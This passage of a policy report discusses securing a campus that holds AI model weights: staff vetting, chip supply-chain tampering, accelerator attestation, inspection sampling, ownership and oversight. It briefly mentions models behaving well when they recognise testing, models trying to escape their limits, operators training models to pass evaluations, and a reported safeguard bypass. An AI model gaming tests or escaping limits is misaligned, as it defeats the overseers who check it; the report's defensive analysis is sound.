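Other methods of vetting staff work poorly on AI models. A model has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate, and it may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The two-person rule relies on two people having different loyalties and making different mistakes, but two copies of one model could have the same flaw. A second model from another developer would be a better check, although it might have learned from similar data. So although AI could reduce the number of people who need the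 top level of access, people would still have to approve operations on the weights.

### How failure shows

Security failures often begin with exceptions to the access rules. For example, a manager grants a week's access to a researcher who needs it before a deadline, and nobody cancels it. Every exception should have an end date and a named person responsible for it. A rising number of renewals would show that the official rules no longer match the work.

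Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. A campus could avoid this by having the door system check everyone's vetting status daily and automatically switch off the badge of anyone who is disqualified.

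Comparing door records with computer logins every night would help detect shared credentials. If someone logs in to a Red Zone computer while the door records place them outside, either another person is using the account or a door record is wrong. The comparison would also catch a colleague who scans an absent employee's badge, as Ding's colleague allegedly did, if no computer activity follows the scan.

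Vendors are harder to track, because there is no record of when an escort leaves them alone. Security staff can send in a tester posing as a repair technician and measure how long escorts leave the tester alone. They can also compare the number of visitors that day with the number of escorts on duty. If 80 vendors came in and only four custodians were free to escort them, the escort log is probably false.

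Backlogs are a sign that managers will soon face pressure to bend the rules. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, describes a backlog at the American cybersecurity agency as it tried to rebuild its workforce. An average waiting time can hide the worst cases, so a campus should also report its oldest open application and its oldest unresolved alert. Government contractors have asked for figures of this kind. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that after contractors complained, the clearance agency is now gathering information on how it handles alerts.

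## Supplying and manufacturing the hardware

Hundreds of people handle an AI accelerator before it reaches the campus, and the campus's security staff have vetted none of them. Any of them could alter the accelerator, which then goes straight into the weight enclave.

### From design to rack

Engineers write code that describes what a chip should do, and software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors. The engineers usually buy some parts of the design ready-made from other companies. A hidden function in one of those parts would end up in every chip made from the design.

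A mask maker then turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates that a chip factory, or fab, uses to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The fab builds up dozens of layers over about three months. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI chips. Someone who altered a mask could add circuits that the designers never drew. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that such an addition could be very small. Their circuit collects a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs leave it almost empty, but a program can fill it by switching the wire over and over, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. A factory test would be very unlikely to trigger it.

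A packaging plant then adds stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Another company mounts the package on a circuit board, adds power supplies and cooling, and builds the boards into servers and racks. Boards are easier to tamper with than chips, because a technician can swap many of their parts by hand.

Finished equipment is also at risk during shipping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how US National Security Agency staff intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers, opened the boxes, installed implants in the equipment and resealed the boxes.

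| Stage | Alteration | Copying | Delay | Could it move to the campus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hidden function in a bought-in part | Stolen design files | Loss of a software licence | Yes, it needs only offices and computers |
| Masks and fabrication | Extra circuits | Stolen masks or process recipes | Blockade, earthquake or missing machine | Only at very high cost |
| Memory and packaging | An extra chip inside the package | Stolen packaging methods | Memory shortage | Packaging possibly, memory hardly |
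| Server assembly and testing | Swapped part or altered firmware | Stolen board designs | One missing component | Yes |
| Shipping | Implant added on the way | Stolen units taken apart for study | Customs or theft | Fewer journeys, but never none |

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends that the Commerce Department map the hardware supply chain component by component, from manufacture to installation. The map would include shipping routes and handling procedures, so that analysts could find where someone might tamper with a delivery.

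### Assembling servers on the campus

Server assembly is the easiest manufacturing stage to move. In April 2026 the server maker Supermicro (2026) announced a new campus in San Jose for system design, manufacturing, testing and service. According to Bisnow, the company leased the site, which has 714,000 square feet of buildings on 32.8 acres. The site's acreage is about 2% of what the illustrative campus would need.

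Supermicro wants the site for extra capacity and faster delivery, and did not mention a security purpose in its announcement. The site will distribute products worldwide, so it will have far more traffic at its gates than a secure campus could accept. The company also manufactures in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

A campus that assembled its own servers would still have to worry that any bare circuit board it bought had been altered at the factory. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on Supermicro boards at subcontractors' factories in China. Supermicro and its customers Apple and Amazon denied the report, investigators hired by Supermicro found no evidence for it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

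The illustrative campus would need only a workshop to assemble its own servers. Its 270 new accelerators a day would fill fewer than four racks of 72. Filling the halls initially would take about 6,900 racks, or nearly ten a day over two years. If each rack were tested for three days, about 30 would be under test at once, drawing about 4 megawatts. Staff could inspect each board before it went into a server and install the firmware themselves. However, the campus would receive loose parts from many more suppliers, and staff would have to keep records on all of them.

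Manufacturers often want failed units back under warranty, but a failed accelerator from a weight enclave may still hold keys or other secrets in its permanent storage. The safest course is to destroy it on site. If 5% of a campus's 500,000 accelerators failed each year and each replacement cost $30,000, giving up the warranty on the failed units would cost $750 million a year.

### Why a chip factory is different

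A fab often costs more than $20 billion, according to eWeek's *Intel to Help Build Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Plant for Robotics*, and a leading-edge one usually takes three to five years to build, even for experienced companies. TSMC, for example, announced its second fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2022. The building is finished, but Manufacturing Dive reports that TSMC does not plan high-volume production until the second half of 2027.

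The campus would use very little of a large fab's output. If each wafer yields enough working chips for 20 accelerators, replacing 100,000 accelerators a year would take about 420 wafers a month, while a large fab can process 20,000. If the campus built a $20 billion fab and used it only for the 500,000 accelerators it needs over five years, the fab would add $40,000 to the cost of each one. At full capacity, the fab could supply 24 million accelerators over the same period, adding about $830 to the cost of each.

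A smaller fab would cost less to build. Tesla plans a research fab in Austin for roughly $3 billion, with an output of a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). Spread over 500,000 accelerators, that is only $6,000 each. But Tesla means to use this fab to test new processes, and the fab has not yet made a chip. Engineers also learn to avoid defects by making many wafers, so a fab that made only a few hundred a month would improve slowly and discard a larger share of its chips.

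Packaging costs less than fabrication but is still a major industrial project. The packaging company Amkor broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025. It plans to invest $7 billion and start production in early 2028.

### Terafab

Tesla's research fab is the first step in Terafab, a joint project with SpaceX and the most ambitious 2026 plan for making chips on one site. The main plant would be in Grimes County, Texas. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs. The plant would make processors and memory, and package chips, in one building. Hong (2026) reports in *Everything's bigger in Texas* that the planned building has 100 million square feet of space, more than five times as much as the world's largest building today. That is about 2,300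 acres of floor, compared with 1,540 acres of land for the whole illustrative campus.

Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wants everything in one place so that engineers can design, make and test a chip, correct the masks and try again without waiting for shipments. However, Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* reports that most of Terafab's chip design will be done in Austin and most of the fabrication elsewhere, because full-scale production needs thousands of acres and 10 gigawatts of power.

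Terafab is at an early stage. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported on December 3 that permits had been filed as the project's construction window opened. Musk aims for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, a timetable he calls "very aggressive". *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that an ASML machine will arrive in early 2027 instead of 2026 because the test line isn't ready for it. Tesla has therefore discussed having Intel make its chips if Terafab falls further behind. Musk says the project could eventually cost more than $100 billion.

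Terafab's backers present it as a way to get more chips sooner, and the governor's announcement gives no security purpose. If it works, it will remove several journeys on which someone could swap or steal a chip. It will also expose every stage to the same fire, power cut or saboteur.

Strict vetting can make a fab harder to staff. SpaceX is a defence contractor, so it can sometimes hire only US citizens and green card holders. Tesla has therefore taken over most of the outside hiring for Terafab, with 112 vacancies on its website against five on SpaceX's, according to 史 (2026), in *马斯克的Terafab被传"进度赶不上雄心" 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*, a Chinese news report. A secure campus that applied one strict rule to everyone could not avoid the restriction by hiring through a partner company.

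### Chips made under government controls

The US government has mostly tried to protect its chips by supervising commercial factories. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004 with a contract with IBM, the Defense Department accredits companies to design, make, package and test chips for sensitive equipment. Accreditation covers, for example, staff clearances and control of the product at each step. The programme is still running, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when they work for the government. They think it could supply some components for an SL5 site if the government cooperated.

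The US government's experience with IBM shows the risk of relying on one trusted factory. In 2015 IBM sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation of chips because too few customers would pay for them. The government was too small a customer to change that decision, so its main trusted supplier fell behind the technology that AI accelerators use.

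The US government's Secure Enclave programme (unrelated to weight enclaves) is meant to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for government use. In September 2024 Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion under the programme. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for partly with $3.2 billion from the programme, and Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the programme. Neither announcement includes details of how Intel would separate government work from commercial work, so outsiders can't judge how well the government work would be protected. An AI developer could seek similar treatment for its own chips, but it would need government backing and a design that Intel could manufacture.

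Split manufacturing is another way to use a factory the buyer doesn't fully trust. One fab makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted fab adds the upper layers. The first fab never sees the complete circuit, which makes it harder to copy the design or to know where to hide a malicious addition. But the two fabs' processes have to match precisely, and any damage to a wafer on the way between them is expensive.

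### Protection built into the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker may control the host, the ordinary computer that sends work to the accelerators. They want each accelerator in a weight enclave to protect its data even if that happens.

Every accelerator would have a secret key that identifies it, set in the chip during manufacture, for instance by burning out tiny fuses. The chip would use this key to sign a record of the firmware it started with, and another computer would check the signature before sending it any model weights. This process is called attestation. A counterfeit without a valid key would fail the check. But if the factory kept a list of the keys, anyone who stole it could make counterfeits that passed, so it would be safer for each chip to generate its own key.

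The accelerator would also control access to its own memory. Weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting them. It restores the host's access only after encrypting the results. Traffic between accelerators is also encrypted, so someone who attached a probe to a cable would learn little.

Data has to be unencrypted while the chip calculates with it, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as for the keys. For example, a mesh of fine wires could detect drilling and make the chip erase its secrets. Such a sensor would have to be extremely reliable. If each of the campus's 500,000 accelerators gave one false alarm a century, the campus would have about 14 a day, and each one could interrupt a training run.

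The draft's accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which makes the manufacturer's signing key a target. In 2022 hackers stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which were for Windows software rather than accelerator firmware, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. A campus would be safer if its chips required the campus's signature as well as the manufacturer's.

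Current products don't meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated such an attack. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could then make an unprotected NVIDIA accelerator appear protected. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a technician on the campus would have.

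Most of these features can't be added to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop and that buyers must approach manufacturers while the chip's basic architecture is still undecided. Their group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Designing and manufacturing a new accelerator takes longer than that, so the companies would already need to own chips with these features. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked hardware protection for data in use fourth among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

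### What a sample can reveal

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, though their draft doesn't specify a sample size. Testers would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would also physically inspect the accelerators for tampering, for example with X-rays or electrical measurements.

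If 5% of all accelerators are altered and inspectors pick 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit. Such a sample is of little use against an attacker who alters only a few units.

| Share altered | Altered units among 500,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
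|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 6% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.6% | About 29,000 |
| A single unit | 1 | 0.01% | 475,000 |

The table's figures are correct only if inspectors always recognise an altered unit. If they miss half of the altered units, and 5% of all units are altered, they will find one in a sample of 60 only 78% of the time. The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, because it involves removing the layers one by one and photographing them under an electron microscope. At $30,000 per chip, destroying 60 would cost $1.8 million and destroying 29,000 would cost $870 million.

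How inspectors choose the sample can matter more than its size. If someone intercepts one truck and alters all 270 accelerators on it, the altered units make up about 0.05% of the campus's total, and a random sample of 60 from the whole campus has a 3% chance of including one. Inspecting one unit from every daily delivery would guarantee that the sample includes an altered one. Inspectors should choose each unit themselves after the truck arrives, so that nobody can prepare an unaltered one for them.

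If someone changes the masks at the fab to add a circuit, every chip made with them will have it, so any sample will include it. But the chips will all match each other, so inspectors can find the change only by comparing a chip with the original design, which the manufacturer may refuse to share.

Managers can measure the inspectors' skill by having another team alter a few units and counting how many the inspectors catch. Warning signs outside the inspection room include a seal number that doesn't match the paperwork, a one-day journey that took three days, or an accelerator whose identity key isn't on the order.

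### What the campus would still depend on

Making chips on the campus would shorten the route from fab to rack, but the fab would need its own steady supply of wafers, gases and specialised chemicals, many of them from Japan. A leading-edge fab would also need the ASML machines that the Shenzhen laboratory has tried to copy. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron (HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026)). It asked ASML about buying 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. According to 史, ASML has not yet included most of that demand in its production forecasts, because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious.

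ASML's engineers install its lithography machines and help keep them running, often working inside customers' fabs for years. A campus with a fab would have to regularly admit foreign technicians and their diagnostic equipment, or accept long stoppages. It should at least put the fab behind its own fence, with no connection to the research network.

A fab would also tie the campus to one generation of technology unless the owner kept paying for new machines. Suppose the work accelerators do per watt doubles every two years. If the campus's fab fell four years behind, the campus would get only a quarter as much computing from 1 gigawatt of electricity as a rival with the latest chips. The owner could then either buy better chips from outside, losing the protection the fab was meant to provide, or keep using its own and fall behind in research.

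For a campus of this size, on-site assembly and careful inspection are a better use of money than a fab, but they wouldn't help in a blockade of Taiwan. Nevo suggests a national reserve of critical AI components, modelled on America's petroleum reserve, and the campus could keep a smaller one. At a failure rate of 5% a year, 25,000 spare accelerators would keep the campus running for a year without deliveries. Unlike oil, the spares would lose much of their value as better chips came out, so the campus should install the oldest spares first and restock the reserve with new ones.

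## Deciding who owns, runs and inspects the site

A company can pay for a secure campus and still not fully control it. A utility can cut the campus's power, a government can deny clearances to its staff, and in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two finished models within hours. Outsiders, meanwhile, worry that only the owner will know what happens inside.

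### Four kinds of owner

| Arrangement | Entry | Power | Clearances | Computers | Decision to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company campus on its own land | The company's guards | A utility or the company's own plant | The company vets staff, but only a government agency can sponsor an official clearance | The company, or the cloud firm it rents from | The company's executives and board, unless the government orders a halt |
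| Company campus on government land | The company at its own fence, and the agency at the outer gate if the land is inside a guarded site | Usually the company, under the lease | The same, with an agency nearby that might sponsor clearances | The company | The company, or the agency if the lease allows it |
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | The agency sets the rules and the contractor applies them | The agency, through the contractor | The government | The government, though a company may own the models | The laboratory's director or the agency |
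| International laboratory | The laboratory, but the host controls roads and visas | The host country | Each member vets its own nationals | The members jointly | The members' council, or the host by cutting the power |

Before a developer builds on leased federal land, both it and the leasing agency need to know whether the agency may enter without notice, whether the agency may order a shutdown, and who will own the data halls when the lease ends. Once 500,000 accelerators are running on the site, evicting the developer would hurt both sides.

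The government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a contractor, Triad National Security, has run it since 2018. When Triad replaced the previous contractor, most employees kept their jobs, and the equipment and secrets stayed where they were. The government can therefore dismiss a poor contractor without losing the laboratory, which it could not do if the company owned the campus.

A contractor can also stop work. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos halted almost everything there after two disks of secret data seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Parts of the laboratory stood idle for months, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The government funded the laboratory, so the director had no investors to answer to. The head of an AI company would find such a pause much harder to justify.

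No government has set up an international AI laboratory. The nearest working model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland. Its agreements with both countries bar their officials from entering without the director-general's consent. The member states decide who takes part, and in November 2024 they ended cooperation with Russia, which affected several hundred scientists. But CERN publishes its results, so a host country would gain little by seizing it, and would be more tempted to seize a laboratory that held a leading AI model.

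### Dependence in both directions

A government can pressure a company that relies on official clearances without giving it an order. Suppose all 60 custodians at the illustrative campus need clearances and 15% of them leave each year. If the clearance agency stopped processing replacements, 51 custodians would remain after one year and 43 after two. The agency could blame a backlog, and the company would struggle to prove otherwise.

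Relying on the state for intelligence has a similar effect. If an intelligence agency shares less about job applicants after a quarrel with the company, the company can't tell whether a lack of warnings means there is no threat.

The state can also put pressure on developers as a customer. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred using the models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never given an American company, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

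The Pentagon could risk this quarrel partly because other companies sell similar models, and in May it announced deals with several of them for its classified networks. If one national campus had the only leading model, the government would have to accept the operator's terms or do without. Even if the government seized the buildings, it could not make the researchers stay.

A government can reduce this dependence by negotiating step-in rights before it signs a contract, so that it can take over the site if the operator fails or leaves. It can also require a copy of the weights to be kept in a distant vault that opens only with two keys, one held by each side. Neither measure helps much unless some government engineers already know how to run the system, so they should practise running it, perhaps for a week each year.

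### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government letter barring foreign nationals from access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, and no official had to enter a building or cut the power.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The government does not publish these letters. Just Security notes that the method had been used before, but never for an order this broad.

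Cybersecurity concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 began when researchers at Amazon, the company's main cloud provider, found a way round the model's safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A developer that rents its computers may therefore have a provider that can test its models and report on them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

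The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein argues that export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But customers who query a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor green card holders. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit. Anthropic still complied the same day. A company in this position has to comply before it can argue its case, and by the time a court ruled, its customers might have moved to a competitor.

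The department loosened the order in stages. In late June it let named organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By then, an official was deciding which outsiders could use a private company's model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that before the department lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

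The government thus gained lasting influence over Anthropic's future models without owning any part of the company's sites. The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing. Moving to a private campus would not have protected Anthropic, and it might have made the order easier to apply. The campus would already have a record of each employee's identity at every door, so the government could exclude foreign researchers and let everyone else keep working.

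Using this power also had drawbacks for the government. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. These drawbacks probably help explain why the controls lasted only 18 days. A campus with no foreign customers would not have had that protection.

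### What the Genesis Mission agreements provide

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the main partnership between the national laboratories and AI companies. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) lists the first organizations to sign memorandums of understanding, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Each organization either had expressed interest in response to a public request or already had a related project with the department.

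A memorandum of this kind is mostly an agreement to continue discussions. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and coordinating work that leaves specific projects to later agreements. The wording may vary between companies. The head of Radical AI, a small company, told FedScoop that it had gone back and forth with the department to customise its memorandum.

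By July 2026 the mission had more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The total includes computing credits, access to models, cloud services and expertise as well as money, and the department does not say how much is cash. A sum of $800 million would buy about 5% of the illustrative campus's chips at the assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator. The consortium includes all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and charities.

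None of these announcements mentions moving an AI company's researchers to a laboratory, or giving the government a right to inspect the companies' offices, hold their model weights or stop their work. They also don't mention any promise of clearances, guards or land for the companies. The mission gives laboratory scientists better tools but does not change the security of the companies that make those tools.

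It may also increase the state's dependence on those companies. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories. As a safeguard, anything partners produce for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one supplier's type of computer. That would help a laboratory change its chips, but replacing a model that thousands of scientists had built their work around would be harder.

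### Hosting abroad: the Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with five times the power of the illustrative campus. Under the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the computers. OpenAI and Oracle are the operators of the first cluster, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Unveils the World's Biggest AI Campus Outside the US*.

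The UAE's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother, controls G42, the site's Emirati builder. The host is therefore more than an ordinary landlord, even though American operators run the site.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the risks of such arrangements. It is the first paper of a nine-month project and leaves the likelihood of each risk to later papers. Google, which builds data centres, funds the project through its charitable arm.

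The host's simplest power would be to switch the site off. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In a power shortage, the government might have to choose between the campus and its own cities, even if it had no quarrel with Washington. It could also refuse visas to the American engineers.

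Seizing the chips would be more drastic. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that the Gulf states might try it if AI became important enough to them. At 2 kilowatts each, 5 gigawatts would run 2.5 million accelerators, worth $75 billion at $30,000 apiece. The host could use them to run any model whose weights are public. The weights of the American models might be encrypted, but the host would have the machines and plenty of time to break in, and current accelerators do not resist physical attacks.

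A host government could inspect the site legally. Brookings points out that governments may have the authority to make companies on their territory disclose data or change how they operate. One answer is a data embassy, which stores a country's information abroad but keeps it under that country's laws. G42 has been offering such embassies to foreign governments, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). A data embassy agreement could stop a court order, but it would not stop soldiers or a power cut.

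The United States has leverage too, because the campus needs a steady supply of American chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for them. But on July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports. Officials could previously apply pressure quietly by delaying a licence, but now they would have to openly restore restrictions on a country that supported the United States in the war with Iran.

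According to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, G42 gives American partners continuous, verifiable visibility of the American chips in the UAE. This should help detect smuggling, but confirming that a chip is in its rack does not show who has entered the room.

A host country can also gain influence by investing in the company. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). A company might hesitate to leave a country whose funds it needed for its next data centre.

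Because of Iran's attacks, the later phases will probably be spread across the UAE instead of filling one site of 26 square kilometres, sources told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the buildings would help protect them against drones, but the same government would still control the electricity supply to all of them.

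Brookings concludes that the question is which work can go to which country, and on what terms. It helps to answer customers' requests from nearby, but training can happen almost anywhere. A developer could therefore run its less capable models in Abu Dhabi and keep the weights of its best models in its home country.

### Whether secrecy hides problems

The owner of a secure campus could give its best model to a favoured politician or general, or train it to secretly obey that person. The owner might also have a commercial reason to hide a dangerous fault.

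Compartments make concealment easier, even if nobody intends them to. Suppose 40 people know that a model has tried to escape its limits, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it to someone outside. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 98.5%. If compartments mean that only five people know, the chance falls to about 41%.

The rules can also be secret, and staff who don't know them can't tell whether their employer is breaking them. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a forum post about the government's 2026 system for reviewing models before release, includes a complaint that officials are classifying the details while most laboratory staff lack clearances.

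The usual reply is that one known site is easier to inspect than a dozen scattered offices and rented data centres, because a single team could cover all its gates and nobody could hide a gigawatt of computing from the electricity company. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the related argument that leading AI across the industry is easier to regulate because it needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure.

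This reply is right about the buildings, but an inspector can know where a campus is and still have no right to enter it. Concentrating development on a campus also removes a check that exists today. Amazon's researchers could look for weaknesses in Fable 5 because they could use it. If a model never left its campus, outsiders would not find its faults by accident, so the owner would have to invite people in to look for them.

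### What each overseer needs to see

Inspectors would need to enter without notice, count the accelerators, and read the door records and electricity meters. They would not need to see the weights. If the operator of the illustrative campus reported that 300,000 accelerators were working, but the meter showed 900 megawatts, enough for 450,000, the inspectors would have good reason to ask what was using the extra power. Idle machines and cooling also use electricity, so a small gap would prove little.

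Belfield describes a finer check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a random chip. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. As with inspecting deliveries, a random sample of 60 would probably be enough to catch at least one busy chip if 5% of the chips were secretly in use. On an air-gapped campus, the auditor would have to send the puzzles from inside, using equipment that both sides trusted.

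Legislators need information about decisions more than about machines. They should see the budget, the list of serious incidents, every case in which a manager overruled a safety objection, and the names of those who can change what the model is trained to do. In the United States, members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one. A member without a cleared technical adviser would have to take the operator's briefing on trust.

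Legislators also have to insist on getting answers. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, asked about the huge plant at Hanford. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only in April 1945, after becoming president. Congress could at least have cut off Hanford's funding, which it could not do to a campus paid for by private investors.

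Outside evaluators need direct access to the model so they can test it without its safeguards, read its reasoning, and examine versions saved during training, since a fault visible in one version may be hidden in a later one. They also need proof that they are testing the model the campus uses. The enclave could calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and the evaluators could compare it with the fingerprint of the running model on a later visit.

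The security rules make it hard for evaluators to keep their tests secret from the operator. Only reviewed and signed programs may run in the weight enclave, so the operator's reviewers would see the tests in advance, and the operator could train the model to pass them. An independent reviewer could check the evaluators' programs instead, or the operator could see them only on the day of the tests, with no training allowed until the tests had finished.

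Evaluators and officials should also agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Anthropic says it, government testers and private groups spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release. The government and the company still drew opposite conclusions from one demonstrated bypass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set standards and a process.

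Whistleblowers already see what they need to in their daily work, but they lack a safe person to tell. On a campus without phones, where guards search bags and software records every message, an employee can hardly contact anyone in private. The site should have a room where staff can speak to an outside inspector cleared to hear everything, and their managers should not learn who has used it.

The law protects such employees unevenly. Federal rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure. Those rules would not protect a custodian whom a company moved from SenL-5 to SenL-1, because a company's private sensitivity level is not a clearance. In 2025 California passed a law to protect AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But an employee at a classified site who gave classified information to a state official could be committing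 a crime.

An outside body can check whether reporting works by having a volunteer submit a false complaint and timing how long it takes to reach the inspector. A campus with 1,500 staff and no complaints in three years probably has a broken reporting system. Other bad signs are that inspectors always find the halls freshly tidied and that evaluators discover incidents before the operator has reported them.

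### Proposals for international inspection

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would begin by testing models, then develop common safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to accept the agency. A registry would give each chip an identity number, and inspectors would randomly check that chips were where their owners claimed.

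Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in a partnership between governments and companies at well-protected facilities. It would start with a pilot project and grow only if the pilot succeeded. He expects all this to take years or decades.

The plan depends on countries being unable to get chips any other way. Belfield wrote it in 2024, when the United States was tightening its export controls. The United States later decided to open exports to the UAE without requiring international inspection, which gave away the plan's main incentive. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would also be weaker if developers learned to train leading models with far fewer chips.

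Nuclear inspection is a weak precedent for entering a secret laboratory. The IAEA does not inspect the American or Russian weapons laboratories. Where it does inspect, its inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but this method would not detect the copying of model weights, because the originals stay in place.

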